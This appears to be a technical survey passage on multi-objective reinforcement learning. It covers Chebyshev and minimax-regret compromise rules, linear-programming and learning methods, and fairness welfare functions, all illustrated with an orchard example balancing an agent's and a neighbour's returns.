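The worst losses equal the largest regrets, and this is true in general. Each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against w. The highest available weighted sum follows whichever line is on top, so its slope never decreases as w increases, which makes it convex. The loss is this convex curve minus the chosen policy's straight line, so it is also convex.

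The loss is convex in w, so it is highest at w = 0 or w = 1. At w = 1 only the agent's return counts, so the loss is the agent's regret, and at w = 0 it is the neighbour's regret. The worst loss over all weights is therefore the larger of the two regrets, so a policy that minimises the larger regret also minimises the worst loss.

The argument extends to any number of parties. Every set of weights that add up to 1 is a weighted average of the extreme sets, each of which puts all the weight on one party. A convex function's value at an average of points can't exceed its highest value at those points, so the loss is again highest at one of the extreme sets.

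B is thus the safest policy when the weight is unknown, although it is not the best policy for any weight. At w = 3/7, where A and C tie, B scores only 0.57 lower than they do.

Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, states this equivalence as a lemma for a related problem. A designer may know the order of the possible rewards but not their sizes, for instance that a ripe apple is better than an unripe one, which is better than nothing. Weng turns this into a multi-objective problem. Each entry of the value vector is the expected discounted number of times the policy earns at least a certain level of reward, and the unknown weights are the gaps between consecutive levels. The lemma is that a policy satisfies the Chebyshev rule if and only if it minimises the worst loss over all possible gaps, a criterion decision theorists call minimax regret.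 As before, the proof is that the worst case puts all the weight on a single entry.

The conclusion depends on the designer having no opinion about w. If the designer can assign probabilities to different weights, a policy's expected weighted sum equals its weighted sum at the average weight. A designer who considers every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely should therefore act as if w = ½ and choose A. No set of probabilities leads to B, because B doesn't have the highest weighted sum at any weight. The argument for B requires a good reason to guard against the worst weight instead of averaging over weights by their probability.

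The designer can often also ask users which options they prefer. *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties* (Wilson, 2025) describes how interactive systems combine such answers with the worst loss. After a user compares two options, the system rules out the weights that conflict with the answer, and it recommends an option once that option's worst loss is small enough. In the orchard, asking the owner to compare A and C is enough. If the owner prefers C, the weight must be below 3/7. Whichever of the two the owner prefers is best for every remaining weight, so the system never recommends B.

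Even a rough idea of the weight can change the choice of policy. Yu and Leitmann consider a decision-maker who knows only that one unit of the second return is worth between one and three units of the first. In the orchard, w would then lie between ¼ and ½, and C would beat B except at w = ½, where they tie. The worst loss within this range is 1 for C, 2 for B and 2.5 for A, so the cautious choice is C. The Chebyshev rule still selects B, because it does not use what the parties have agreed. Yu and Leitmann object to this kind of mismatch and argue that models should be made to fit the decision.

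### Perny and Weng's linear program

Yu and Leitmann's formula gives a rule for choosing among policies, but listing all the policies of a Markov decision process is usually impractical. Perny and Weng showed in 2010 how to find the Chebyshev choice directly. For a value vector v, they minimise

maxᵢ λᵢ(idealᵢ − vᵢ) + ε Σᵢ λᵢ(idealᵢ − vᵢ).

The first term is the largest weighted regret. The second adds a tiny fraction ε of the total weighted regret to break ties. Suppose the orchard had a fourth policy that yielded (6, 7). It would dominate B's (6, 4), but the largest regret under both is the agent's 4, so the plain Chebyshev rule would score them equally. With ε = 0.01 and both weights equal to 1, B scores 4.08 and the new policy scores 4.05. The extra term ensures that the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal.

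The weights λᵢ put the regrets on a common scale:

λᵢ = wᵢ / (idealᵢ − nadir estimateᵢ).

If every wᵢ is 1, each regret is a fraction of what that party has at stake. In the orchard example, B's regrets are then 1/2 and 2/3, while A and C each leave one party with a regret of 1, so the rule still selects B.

A designer who wants to favour one party can raise its wᵢ. Suitable weights can make the rule select any Pareto-optimal policy, which is not possible with a weighted sum of returns. Among the orchard's three deterministic policies, the rule selects B when the agent's λ is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the neighbour's, A when it is higher, and C when it is lower.

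The usual dynamic-programming methods don't work for this objective, which isn't linear and makes the best policy depend on the starting state. Perny and Weng use a linear program instead, meaning that they minimise a linear function subject to linear constraints. The program is as follows:

minimise z + ε Σᵢ λᵢ(idealᵢ − Σₛ Σₐ Rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a))

subject to

1. z ≥ λᵢ(idealᵢ − Σₛ Σₐ Rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a)) for every party i,
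2. Σₐ x(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ Σₐ T(s′, a, s) x(s′, a) = μ(s) for every state s,
3. x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The main variables, x(s, a), are the expected numbers of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted by γ. Party i's expected return is the sum of Rᵢ(s, a)x(s, a) over all states and actions, where Rᵢ(s, a) is party i's reward when the agent takes action a in state s. This return is linear in x, though not in the policy's probabilities.

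The variable z stands for the largest weighted regret. The first set of constraints requires z to be at least as large as each party's weighted regret, and minimising z makes it equal to the largest of them. This replaces the maximum, which a linear program can't contain, with one linear constraint per party.

The second set of constraints ensures that the counts are possible. T(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a leads from state s′ to state s, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The constraints require the discounted number of visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals from any state. Without them, the solution could count rewards for actions in states that the agent rarely reaches. If the designer knows the starting state, μ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Otherwise, μ can be uniform over the possible starting states.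 The last set of constraints rules out negative counts.

Given the program's solution, the agent's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total count for all actions in s.

The one-state problem that Roijers and colleagues use is small enough to solve by hand. Its three actions pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, the second constraint becomes

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.9(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 1,

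so the three counts add up to 10. The ideal vector is (30, 30), from taking the first or the second action every time. Always taking the third yields (10, 10), with regrets of 20. With both λs equal to 1, the program sets x₁ = x₂ = 5 and x₃ = 0, which yields (15, 15) and reduces z to 15. Dividing each count by 10 gives the policy, which takes the first two actions with probability one half each and never takes the apparent compromise.

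Perny and Weng find that in some problems, and perhaps most, only a randomised policy achieves the best compromise. The program's policy randomises whenever it visits certain states, while the orchard's coin toss happens once at the start, but both methods can have the same value vector. If the best compromise is to toss a coin once between two policies, the program's probabilities reproduce the average visit counts of that coin toss, so in states that mostly the first policy reaches, the agent mostly acts as the first policy would. Tossing a fresh coin between the complete policies at each step would produce different visit counts.

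If the agent may randomise in the orchard, scaling changes the result. Without scaling, the Chebyshev rule mixes A and C with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7. With Perny and Weng's scaling and equal wᵢ, it chooses the fair coin, because each party then gives up half of what it has at stake. The fair coin has value vector (6, 5), and a fixed weight couldn't single it out.

### The grid experiments

Perny and Weng tested the program on a robot moving around a square grid. The robot could go left, up, right or down, and in open space a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. It started in the upper left corner, and γ was 0.9.

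Each move in each state had two rewards. To make the objectives conflict, Perny and Weng drew one reward, chosen at random, from between 0 and 0.5 and the other from between 0.5 and 1. They generated 100 such problems, solved each with both a weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule, and plotted the resulting value vectors. The Chebyshev results were always balanced, while with the weighted sum one objective usually did much better than the other.

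Perny and Weng made the second experiment harder. For each of the four moves available in the starting state, they chose one objective at random and added 5 to its reward, while the other rewards were at most 1. A deterministic policy always makes the same move from the starting state, so it gives the bonus to the same objective every time. Perny and Weng point out that all deterministic policies were therefore unbalanced. A randomised policy can divide the bonus by choosing between moves that favour different objectives, and the Chebyshev results were again well balanced.

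These experiments show that the program works and that balanced policies exist even where every deterministic policy is lopsided. They are weaker evidence that the rule makes good compromises. The Chebyshev rule minimises the largest regret, so balanced regrets are to be expected. Maximising an equally weighted sum gives the highest total by definition, and a balanced policy gives up some of that total. The rewards for both objectives also came from the same distributions, so their ideal values were similar and equal regrets meant roughly equal returns. If one party's ideal value were 100 and the other's were 8, equal regrets would leave them with very different returns.

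### Ordered weighted regret

The Chebyshev rule chooses a policy based almost entirely on the largest regret of any party. Suppose one policy leaves three parties with regrets of (6, 0, 0) and another with (5.9, 5.9, 5.9). The rule selects the second, which lowers the first party's regret by 0.1 and raises each of the others' by 5.9.

In 2011, Ogryczak, Perny and Weng proposed a milder rule, which minimises the ordered weighted regret. The rule sorts the regrets from largest to smallest, multiplies each by a weight for its rank, and adds up the results. The weights add up to 1 and never increase down the list, so a larger regret never gets less weight than a smaller one. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first policy scores 3.6 and the second 5.9, so the rule selects the first.

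The weights are assigned to ranks rather than to particular parties, so swapping two parties' regrets doesn't change the score. Putting all the weight on the largest regret gives the Chebyshev rule. Equal weights give the average regret, which leads to the same choice as p = 1.

With two parties, there is only one weight to set. If α is the weight on the larger regret, the orchard's policies score 6α for A, 4 for B and 8α for C, so B beats A only if α is above 2/3. With α = 0.6, the larger regret counts one and a half times as much as the smaller, but the rule still selects A, the selfish policy.

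Randomising lowers the threshold for α to 4/7. Above it, the rule switches from A to the mixture that gives both parties a regret of 24/7, and raising α further has no effect. Changing the exponent p moves the choice gradually along the segment, so a designer who wants a policy between these two, such as the mixture at p = 2, can get it by adjusting p but not α.

It may seem hard to fit sorting into a linear program, because the order of the regrets changes from policy to policy. The restriction on the weights solves this. If the weights never increase, matching the largest weight with the largest regret gives the highest score of any matching. The program can therefore require z to be at least as large as the score under every matching, and minimise z as before. For two parties this takes two constraints:

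z ≥ αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂ and z ≥ αr₂ + (1 − α)r₁.

For ten parties there would be more than 3.6 million matchings, but a shorter formulation exists. The sum of the k largest regrets equals the lowest value, over all numbers t, of

k × t + Σᵢ max(rᵢ − t, 0),

which a linear program can handle with a few extra variables. Adding up such sums gives the ordered score. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, are equivalent to 0.3 times the largest regret, plus 0.2 times the sum of the two largest, plus 0.1 times the sum of all three. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* confirms that for linear programs the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when the weights are non-increasing.

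Ordered weights can also replace the small ε term. They give the largest weight to the worst result, the second largest to the second worst, and so on. Ogryczak (2008), in *Reference Point Method with Importance Weighted Partial Achievements*, argues that adding an average to the worst result, as the ε term does, can cause inconsistencies.

### Parties that count for more

Sometimes the parties shouldn't count equally, for instance because one of them stands for several people. Multiplying that party's regret by a larger number gives it more weight, but can also move it up the order. A small regret multiplied by 3 may become the largest on the list, and then it receives the largest rank weight as well. *Reference point method with importance weighted ordered partial achievements* describes an alternative that leaves the regrets unchanged and gives more important parties a larger share of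 the list.

If the neighbour in the orchard is a family of three, each with the regret previously assigned to the neighbour, the list has four entries, three for the family and one for the agent. With α = 0.8, the upper half of the list shares a weight of 0.8 and the lower half shares 0.2, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Policy | Sorted regrets | Score with one neighbour | Score with a family of three |
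|---|---|---|---|
| A (selfish) | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| B (sharing) | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (self-sacrificing) | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The rule selects B with one neighbour and C with the family, because C's large regret now falls on only one person in four. Tripling the neighbour's regrets instead would have given 14.4 for A, 10.4 for B and 6.4 for C. That also selects C, but it counts a loss of 18 under A, more than twice what anyone in the orchard could lose. A party's importance doesn't have to equal a whole number of people, since the party can occupy any fraction of the list.

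*A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Ogryczak, Perny and Weng, 2013) applies this weighted version to Markov decision processes. It measures each party's shortfall from a chosen reference point and again solves the problem with a linear program, tested on robot navigation and inventory management. Like the 2010 program, it requires the designer to know the transition probabilities and rewards before the agent starts to act.

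## Learning a closest-to-ideal policy from experience

A learning agent usually starts without the transition probabilities that Perny and Weng's linear program requires, so it has to estimate returns from the episodes it plays. The Chebyshev rule makes this harder because the agent must estimate each party's ideal value as well as that party's return under the current policy. To learn a party's ideal value, the agent has to pursue that party's reward alone for part of its training.

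Errors in the estimated ideal vector can change which policy looks best. Suppose the orchard agent has tried A and B but not C, so the most it has seen the neighbour get is 4. With (10, 4) as the estimated ideal, the largest regret is 2 under A and 4 under B, so the agent chooses A. It then has no reason to look for C, and so may not discover that the neighbour could get more than 4. Overestimates can also change the choice. If one lucky season leads the agent to set the neighbour's ideal at 14, the largest regrets are 12 under A, 10 under B and 8 under C, so the agent chooses C.

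### Chebyshev Q-learning

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé proposed an early method in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They adapted Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with an estimate of the return from taking each action in each state. Their version has one table per objective. When action a leads from state s to state s′ with reward rᵢ for objective i, the agent updates

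Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α(rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)),

where α sets the size of the correction and a′ is the action the agent currently prefers in s′. It prefers the action with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ − Qᵢ(s, a)|.

Here zᵢ is the best value the agent has seen so far for objective i, plus a small offset that keeps the target slightly better than any value seen. The agent takes the preferred action except when it occasionally explores.

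Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, say this way of choosing actions gives better results than linear weights. But it finds the best compromise for each state separately, which may not produce the best compromise overall.

Suppose each season is dry or wet with equal probability, and the agent sees which before it acts. Each pair below lists the agent's return first and the neighbour's second.

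| Season | Favour itself | Share | Favour the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | (9, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 6) |
| Wet | (6, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 9) |

In a dry season the ideal vector is (9, 6), and the agent shares because the largest regret from sharing is 5, compared with 6 and 9 for the other two actions. It shares in a wet season for the same reason, so its value vector is (4, 4). Favouring itself in dry seasons and the neighbour in wet ones would give (4.5, 4.5), which is better for both. Using one ideal vector for both seasons, such as (9, 9), doesn't help, because the agent still shares in each.

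The tables also leave out rewards that the parties have already received. Suppose the neighbour gets 4 in spring whatever the agent does, and in autumn the agent chooses between (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6). The ideal vector for the whole year is (6, 10), and the best choice is (3, 3), which leaves each party with a regret of 3. But in autumn the tables contain only autumn's returns, whose largest distances from (6, 10) are 10, 7 and 6, so the agent chooses (0, 6) and ends the year with nothing. Including past rewards in the state would fix this, but the agent would have many more states to learn about. The first problem would remain, because it comes from balancing every season separately instead of on average.

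Ordinary Q-learning avoids both problems because it maximises a sum of rewards, which can be done by maximising the sum of the remaining rewards from every state. The largest regret is not a sum of rewards, so the same reasoning does not apply to it.

### Alternating between the parties

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, apply the rule to the return of the whole policy. They minimise

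maxᵢ λᵢ(idealᵢ + ι − vᵢ),

where v is the policy's value vector, the λᵢ are weights that the designer chooses and ι is a small offset. The offset allows the weights to select extreme policies. If the orchard agent may mix A and C, then without an offset every pair of positive weights gives C some probability. With ι = 0.1, the rule selects A alone once the agent's weight is at least 61 times the neighbour's.

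Qiu and colleagues' method relies on two substitutions. The largest weighted regret equals the highest weighted average of those regrets, since the highest average puts all its weight on the largest. Each ideal value equals the return of the best policy for that party alone, which the agent can learn as an extra policy. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies each party's averaging weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that party's estimated regret, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
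2. For each party, it computes the policy that looks best for that party alone.
3. It computes a main policy that maximises the weighted sum of returns under the current weights, which is an ordinary single-reward problem.
4. It runs all these policies for an episode and adds the results to its data.

The return estimates are deliberately optimistic because they include a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus helps the agent discover policy C, since behaviour that might be good for the neighbour looks attractive until the agent has tested it.

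Once the agent has good estimates in the orchard, the main policy alternates between A and C. At equal weights, the main policy is A, which leaves the neighbour with a regret of 6 and the agent with none, so the neighbour's weight grows. When that weight passes 4/7, the main policy switches to C, and the agent's regret of 8 shifts weight back to the agent. In the long run, the main policy is A in about 4/7 of the rounds and C in the rest. The final policy picks one of the rounds at random and follows that round's policy throughout. This gives the mixture of A and C that the Chebyshev rule selects when the agent knows everything in advance.

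Qiu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy's largest weighted regret is within ε of the minimum after about

H⁴S²A/ε²

rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee is for the worst case and far from practical: with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives 6.4 billion rounds. It covers only randomised policies, and they leave an efficient method for deterministic ones as an open question.

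A designer who changes the weights λᵢ has to run this algorithm again, so a second version separates exploration from planning. The agent first explores wherever its estimates are most uncertain, ignoring the weights, and then computes a policy for any weights from the stored data. The exploration bound is larger by a factor of H², or 400 for episodes of 20 steps. With two parties, the bound for exploring once is smaller than the bound for rerunning the first version only if the designer wants more than about 200 sets of weights, because the first version also runs a separate policy for each party in every round. The entries of the value vector are generic rewards in these proofs, so they could be different people's returns, as long as the agent observes each person's reward.

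### Learning with gradients

A table is impractical for a robot with cameras or a system that recommends videos. The policy is then usually a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and training repeatedly changes the parameters along the gradient, the direction that most improves the training objective. Under the Chebyshev rule, the gradient depends only on the objective with the largest weighted regret, so it can change abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst.

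*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. The critic estimates a separate value for each objective, and the actor computes a gradient for each. The algorithm weights these gradients to balance finding a direction that improves every objective against emphasizing objectives with large weighted regrets. It averages the gradient weights over time to prevent abrupt changes.

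They subtract each return from an estimated upper bound instead of learning the ideal vector. They argue that the bound needn't be tight because it doesn't change which policies are Pareto-optimal. That is reasonable if the goal is to explore many trade-offs by varying the weights, but a loose bound affects which policy is chosen at fixed weights, as the overestimate of 14 for the neighbour showed.

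Their theorem guarantees that, with about 1/ε² samples, the algorithm comes within ε of a Pareto-stationary policy, apart from any error in the critic. A policy is Pareto-stationary if no small change to its parameters would improve every objective. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but a poor policy can be too if only a large change would improve it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the largest regret is small.

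Under the schedule that gives this rate, the algorithm barely responds to regret and is close to using a fixed weighted sum. In round t, the new gradient weights count for only p²/t² of the average, where p is the smallest weight the designer set. With p = 0.2, these fractions add up to less than 0.07 over any number of rounds, so the initial gradient weights always make up more than 93% of the average.

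Hairi and colleagues tested the method on logs from the video app Kuaishou, with clicks, likes, comments, dislikes and watch time as objectives. It scored highest of five methods on clicks, likes and watch time, but led the next-best method on each by only about 1% or less. Compared with a policy that imitated the logs, it had 7% more watch time and 4% fewer comments. It ranked third on dislikes. All five objectives measure users' responses to videos rather than their welfare.

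### Smoothing the maximum

Another response is to replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ × regretᵢ / μ).

When μ is close to zero, the formula almost exactly equals the largest weighted regret. As μ grows, the smaller regrets count for more, and the formula ranks policies almost as a weighted sum would. For example, if two objectives have weighted regrets of 0.6 and 0.4, the exponential terms give the larger one about 55% of the influence at μ = 1, 88% at μ = 0.1 and nearly all of it at μ = 0.01.

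Smoothing also breaks ties, as Perny and Weng's ε term does. With μ = 1 and both λs equal to 1, a policy that yields (6, 7) scores about 4.05 and B, which yields (6, 4), scores about 4.69. Lower scores are preferred, so the rule selects the better policy, (6, 7). Qiu and colleagues prove that the smoothed rule selects only Pareto-optimal policies if the agent may randomise and every weight is positive. With m objectives, the smoothed score exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m.

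A fixed μ is hard to choose because the regrets change as the policy improves, so PASTA, a method by Murillo-González and colleagues, adjusts μ during training. It gradually lowers μ, but raises it again when too many pairs of objectives have conflicting gradients, meaning that a step that helps one would hurt the other. It also removes the conflicting part of each gradient before combining the gradients. To avoid estimating an ideal vector directly, PASTA rescales each objective's returns so that the lowest seen in training is 0 and the highest is 1, then sets the ideal slightly above 1.

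The experiments tested PASTA on a wheeled robot that had to find objects, explore an area and limit its exposure. They included five training runs for each of eight sets of weights, and the results were scored by hypervolume.

| Method | Average hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Plain Chebyshev rule | 0.122 |
| Linear weights | 0.199 |
| Best fixed smoothing (μ = 10) | 0.200 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |
| PASTA without removing gradient conflicts | 0.187 |
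| PASTA with μ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| PASTA without raising μ during conflicts | 0.295 |

The plain Chebyshev rule did much worse than linear weights, even though it can in theory reach more of the Pareto front. PASTA did much better than either, but its adaptive smoothing explains little of the gain. A fixed μ of 5 did equally well within PASTA, although Murillo-González and colleagues report that it was the worst setting for some sets of weights. Removing gradient conflicts mattered far more than adaptive smoothing. As the paper describes the update, the actor adds the adjusted gradients with equal weight, and the smoothed weights affect only how the critic learns. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for removing gradient conflicts than for the Chebyshev rule.

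Limiting exposure is the objective closest to protecting others, because it stands in for not disturbing a fragile habitat. But the reward measures only exposure, not how any animal fares.

### Learning a set and choosing afterwards

These methods learn one compromise for weights set in advance. The alternative is to learn several policies and choose among them after seeing their value vectors. When the vector's entries are different people's returns, the parties can then see what is possible before they agree on a rule. The agent can also correct its estimate of the ideal vector without retraining.

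Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, train a small set of policies that gradually specialise in different trade-offs. Each episode comes with a set of linear weights. The algorithm estimates how well each policy would score under those weights and assigns the episode to the policy with the highest estimate. It trains each policy only on the episodes assigned to it.

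On three simulated walking and running robots, the method achieved a hypervolume 7% to 14% higher than the best of three earlier methods. It also did better than the same number of policies trained on randomly assigned episodes, so the gain didn't come just from having more policies. Among sets of two to five policies, three policies worked best for two of the robots and five for the other. The objectives included speed and energy use, but not other parties' returns.

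Zhang and colleagues prove that, under linear weights, the single best policy in a fixed set is at least as good as any mixture. This is not true under the Chebyshev rule, where a mixture of A and C is better than either alone. Solving a small linear program with one variable per learned policy gives the right proportions, and the agent needs no further experience.

If the agent may randomise, it can therefore apply the Chebyshev rule to a set of policies learned with linear weights. Qiu and colleagues prove that the value vectors of all randomised policies form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Every Pareto-optimal point is a mixture of corners, each of which is best for some fixed weights. However, there may be too many corners to learn, and a small set can miss one that matters. If the agent must use one deterministic policy, the set also leaves out policies like B, which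 no fixed weights select. An agent that learns the compromise directly does not use experience on trade-offs that nobody will choose, but it must learn again if the parties change their minds, unless it has already explored for all weights.

### How conflict raises the cost of learning

Learning a set is cheap when the same experience is useful for several policies. Zhang and colleagues measure how far this fails with a conflict coefficient, Γ. They assume that K basic policies, mixed in various proportions, account for the optimal policies under all the weights. At each step of an episode, every basic policy has some probability of being in each state and taking each action. Γ is the largest difference between one policy's probabilities and the average of all K, over all steps and policies. They measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence,

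Σ (policy's probability)² / (average probability) − 1.

If all the policies behave identically, Γ is 0. Suppose there are two policies, and at some step one is always in the agent's half of the orchard and the other is always in the neighbour's. Wherever either policy goes, the average probability is half that policy's own, so Γ is 2 − 1 = 1. If each policy is instead in its original half three quarters of the time and in the other half a quarter of the time, and both act the same way within each half, Γ is 0.25. With K policies, Γ can't exceed K − 1.

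They prove that learning regret over T episodes is at most about

H√(C(1 + Γ)T),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where C measures how hard it is to explore everything the policies might do. They also prove a lower bound of about H√((1 + Γ)T), so the dependence on Γ is real and not a weakness of the proof. Raising Γ from 0 to 1 multiplies the bound by about 1.4. To keep the average learning regret per episode the same, the agent needs twice as many episodes. With ten completely separate policies it would need ten times as many, as if it had to learn each one from scratch.

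In a test with two goals, moving the goals further apart raised Γ from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1. Assigning episodes to specialised policies reduced learning regret by 0, 5.8 and 36 at these three settings. The trend is consistent with the theory, but Γ alone cannot explain the last increase, because 1 + Γ grew by only 15% while the reduction in regret grew sixfold. Distant goals may also increase the regret from each mistake.

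The coefficient compares behaviour, not interests. Two policies that go opposite ways around a tree can have a Γ of 1 even if the parties barely care which way the agent goes. The theorem also assumes linear weights, so its bound doesn't directly apply to learning a Chebyshev compromise.

### Steering average returns towards a target set

A designer can also specify acceptable outcomes instead of measuring distance from an ideal. In *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021), the designer chooses a convex set of value vectors, such as all those that give each party at least 5. The agent tries to bring its average return over many episodes into this set, even if opponents do all they can to prevent it.

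This approach extends a result that Blackwell proved in 1956 for repeated one-step games. For any opponent behaviour, an agent that knew it in advance must have some policy that would put the expected returns in the target set, but the policy can differ from one behaviour to another. After each episode, the agent finds the point of the set nearest to its average return so far. It then plays the next episode to move the average towards that point, treating this as an ordinary game with one reward. In the orchard example, if the average is (8, 3) and both parties should get at least 5, the nearest point is (8, 5), so the agent spends the next season maximising the neighbour's return.

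If the target set is out of reach, the algorithms bring the average return about as close to it as the agent can guarantee. For example, if the neighbour's behaviour is fixed and the target set contains only the ideal vector, (10, 8), the closest average return is the compromise that Yu and Leitmann's distance formula selects at p = 2.

Yu and colleagues consider one player with several goals, such as a car's speed, safety and comfort. A designer could add other people's returns to the vector, but the guarantee would then assume that those people might act against their own interests. If the opponents' policies are fixed, the average approaches the set faster, and the agent can minimise a separate cost at the same time.

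## Judging a policy by what each party receives

No policy in the orchard yields the ideal vector, (10, 8). The neighbour lives on the fruit it gets, however much it could have had if the agent had worked only for the neighbour. This suggests judging a policy by the returns it gives people, ignoring how far those returns fall short of the ideal.

Because regret is measured from the ideal vector, adding a policy can change the choice among the others even if the new policy is not chosen. Suppose the agent could also cut down the trees and sell the wood, for returns of (13, 0). The agent's ideal return rises from 10 to 13, and the largest regret becomes 6 under A, 7 under B, 11 under C and 8 under the new policy. Among deterministic policies, the Chebyshev rule switches from B to A, although the returns of A and B have not changed. A rule that scores each policy only by its own returns ranks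 A and B the same way whatever other policies are available.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function turns the parties' returns into one number. Max-min welfare is the smallest return any party gets. It is 2 under A, 4 under B and 2 under C, so B ranks highest.

The generalised Gini function works like the ordered weighted regret, but it sorts returns instead of regrets and gives smaller returns at least as much weight as larger ones. With weight ω on the smaller of two returns and 1 − ω on the larger, A scores 10 − 8ω, B scores 6 − 2ω and C scores 8 − 6ω, so B scores highest when ω exceeds 2/3. The function equals max-min welfare at ω = 1 and half the total return at ω = ½.

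Nash welfare is the product of the returns, which is 20 for A, 24 for B and 16 for C, so it also selects B. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the returns' logarithms, so doubling one party's return exactly makes up for halving another's.

These functions require different comparisons between the parties. Max-min welfare requires only knowing who is worse off, so a return of 4 for the neighbour must really be better than a return of 2 for the agent. The Gini function also requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses. At ω = 0.8, one unit for the worse-off party counts as much as four for the better-off party. Nash welfare requires neither comparison because it depends only on proportional changes in each party's return. Changing either party's units therefore doesn't affect which policy is chosen, but a return of zero must be a meaningful baseline for each party.

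If the agent follows A with probability p and C otherwise, the returns are 2 + 8p and 8 − 6p. Their product is 16 + 52p − 48p², which is highest at p = 13/24 and gives returns of about (6.33, 4.75). Max-min welfare is highest when the two returns are equal, at p = 3/7, where each party receives about 5.43. The Chebyshev rule without scaling gives about (6.57, 4.57).

A single formula connects these choices. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, adopt a measure from network engineering called α-fairness, which adds up

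return^(1−α) / (1 − α)

over the parties, or the logarithms of the returns if α = 1. At α = 0 this is the total return, at α = 1 it leads to the same choice as Nash welfare, and as α grows it approaches max-min. In the orchard, the best mixture moves from (7.24, 4.07) at α = 0.5 to (6.33, 4.75) at α = 1 and (5.88, 5.09) at α = 2.

### Lorenz dominance

A designer who wants fairness but doesn't want to commit to a formula can use Lorenz dominance, which economists use to compare income distributions. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) applies it to value vectors. Lorenz dominance is based on the transfer principle: moving value from a better-off party to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the amount is no more than the gap between them, so (10, 10) is better than (14, 6).

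Lorenz dominance compares the running totals of each policy's returns, added from smallest to largest. These totals are (2, 12) for A, (4, 10) for B and (2, 10) for C. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its totals are all at least as high and at least one is higher. Both A and B dominate C, but neither dominates the other, since A has the larger total and B the larger minimum. Perny and colleagues cite a theorem that one vector Lorenz-dominates another exactly when a series of such transfers and Pareto improvements can turn the second into the first.

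Lorenz dominance requires returns on a common scale but no weights. Depending on the problem, it may still leave many policies to choose from. Perny and colleagues give a problem with 2^N Pareto-optimal value vectors, of which only two are Lorenz-optimal. At N = 10, those two are (511, 512) and (512, 511), out of 1,024. In a slightly modified problem, Lorenz dominance rules out none of the deterministic policies' value vectors, and their number still grows exponentially with the number of states.

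### Four axioms for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, try to settle the choice of welfare function with axioms. They propose four:

1. **Pareto optimality.** A policy that gives some party more and nobody less gets a higher score.
2. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.** The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each party's returns under them. If two other policies, possibly with different rewards, have the same ratios, they must rank the same way.
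3. **Anonymity.** Swapping the parties' reward functions doesn't change a policy's score.
4. **Continuity.** If one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as the middle one.

If every state offers at least four actions, any score that satisfies all four axioms provably ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does. Max-min violates the first two axioms. The Gini function, with positive and strictly decreasing weights, violates only the second.

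In the orchard, moving from (4, 4) to C's (2, 8) halves the agent's return and doubles the neighbour's, and so does moving from (8, 2) to (4, 4). By the second axiom, if (2, 8) is better than (4, 4), then (4, 4) must be better than (8, 2). But by anonymity (8, 2) has the same score as (2, 8), so (2, 8) would be both better and worse than (4, 4). Assuming (2, 8) is worse leads to the same contradiction, so the two must tie. B's (6, 4) Pareto-dominates (4, 4), so B must beat C. The same reasoning ties any two pairs of positive returns with the same product, so for two parties the result doesn't need continuity.

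Without the second axiom, many other rules are possible, including the total return and the Gini function. The case for Nash welfare therefore depends on whether that axiom is reasonable, and Mandal and Gan's own counterexample to max-min gives some reason to doubt it. With episodes of eight steps, the choice is between a policy with returns (4, 4) and one with returns (6, 3), and max-min selects the first. If the second party's rewards quadruple, the returns become (4, 16) and (6, 12), and max-min selects the second policy instead. This switch violates the axiom because the ratio between each party's returns under the two policies hasn't changed. Nash welfare selects the second policy both times.

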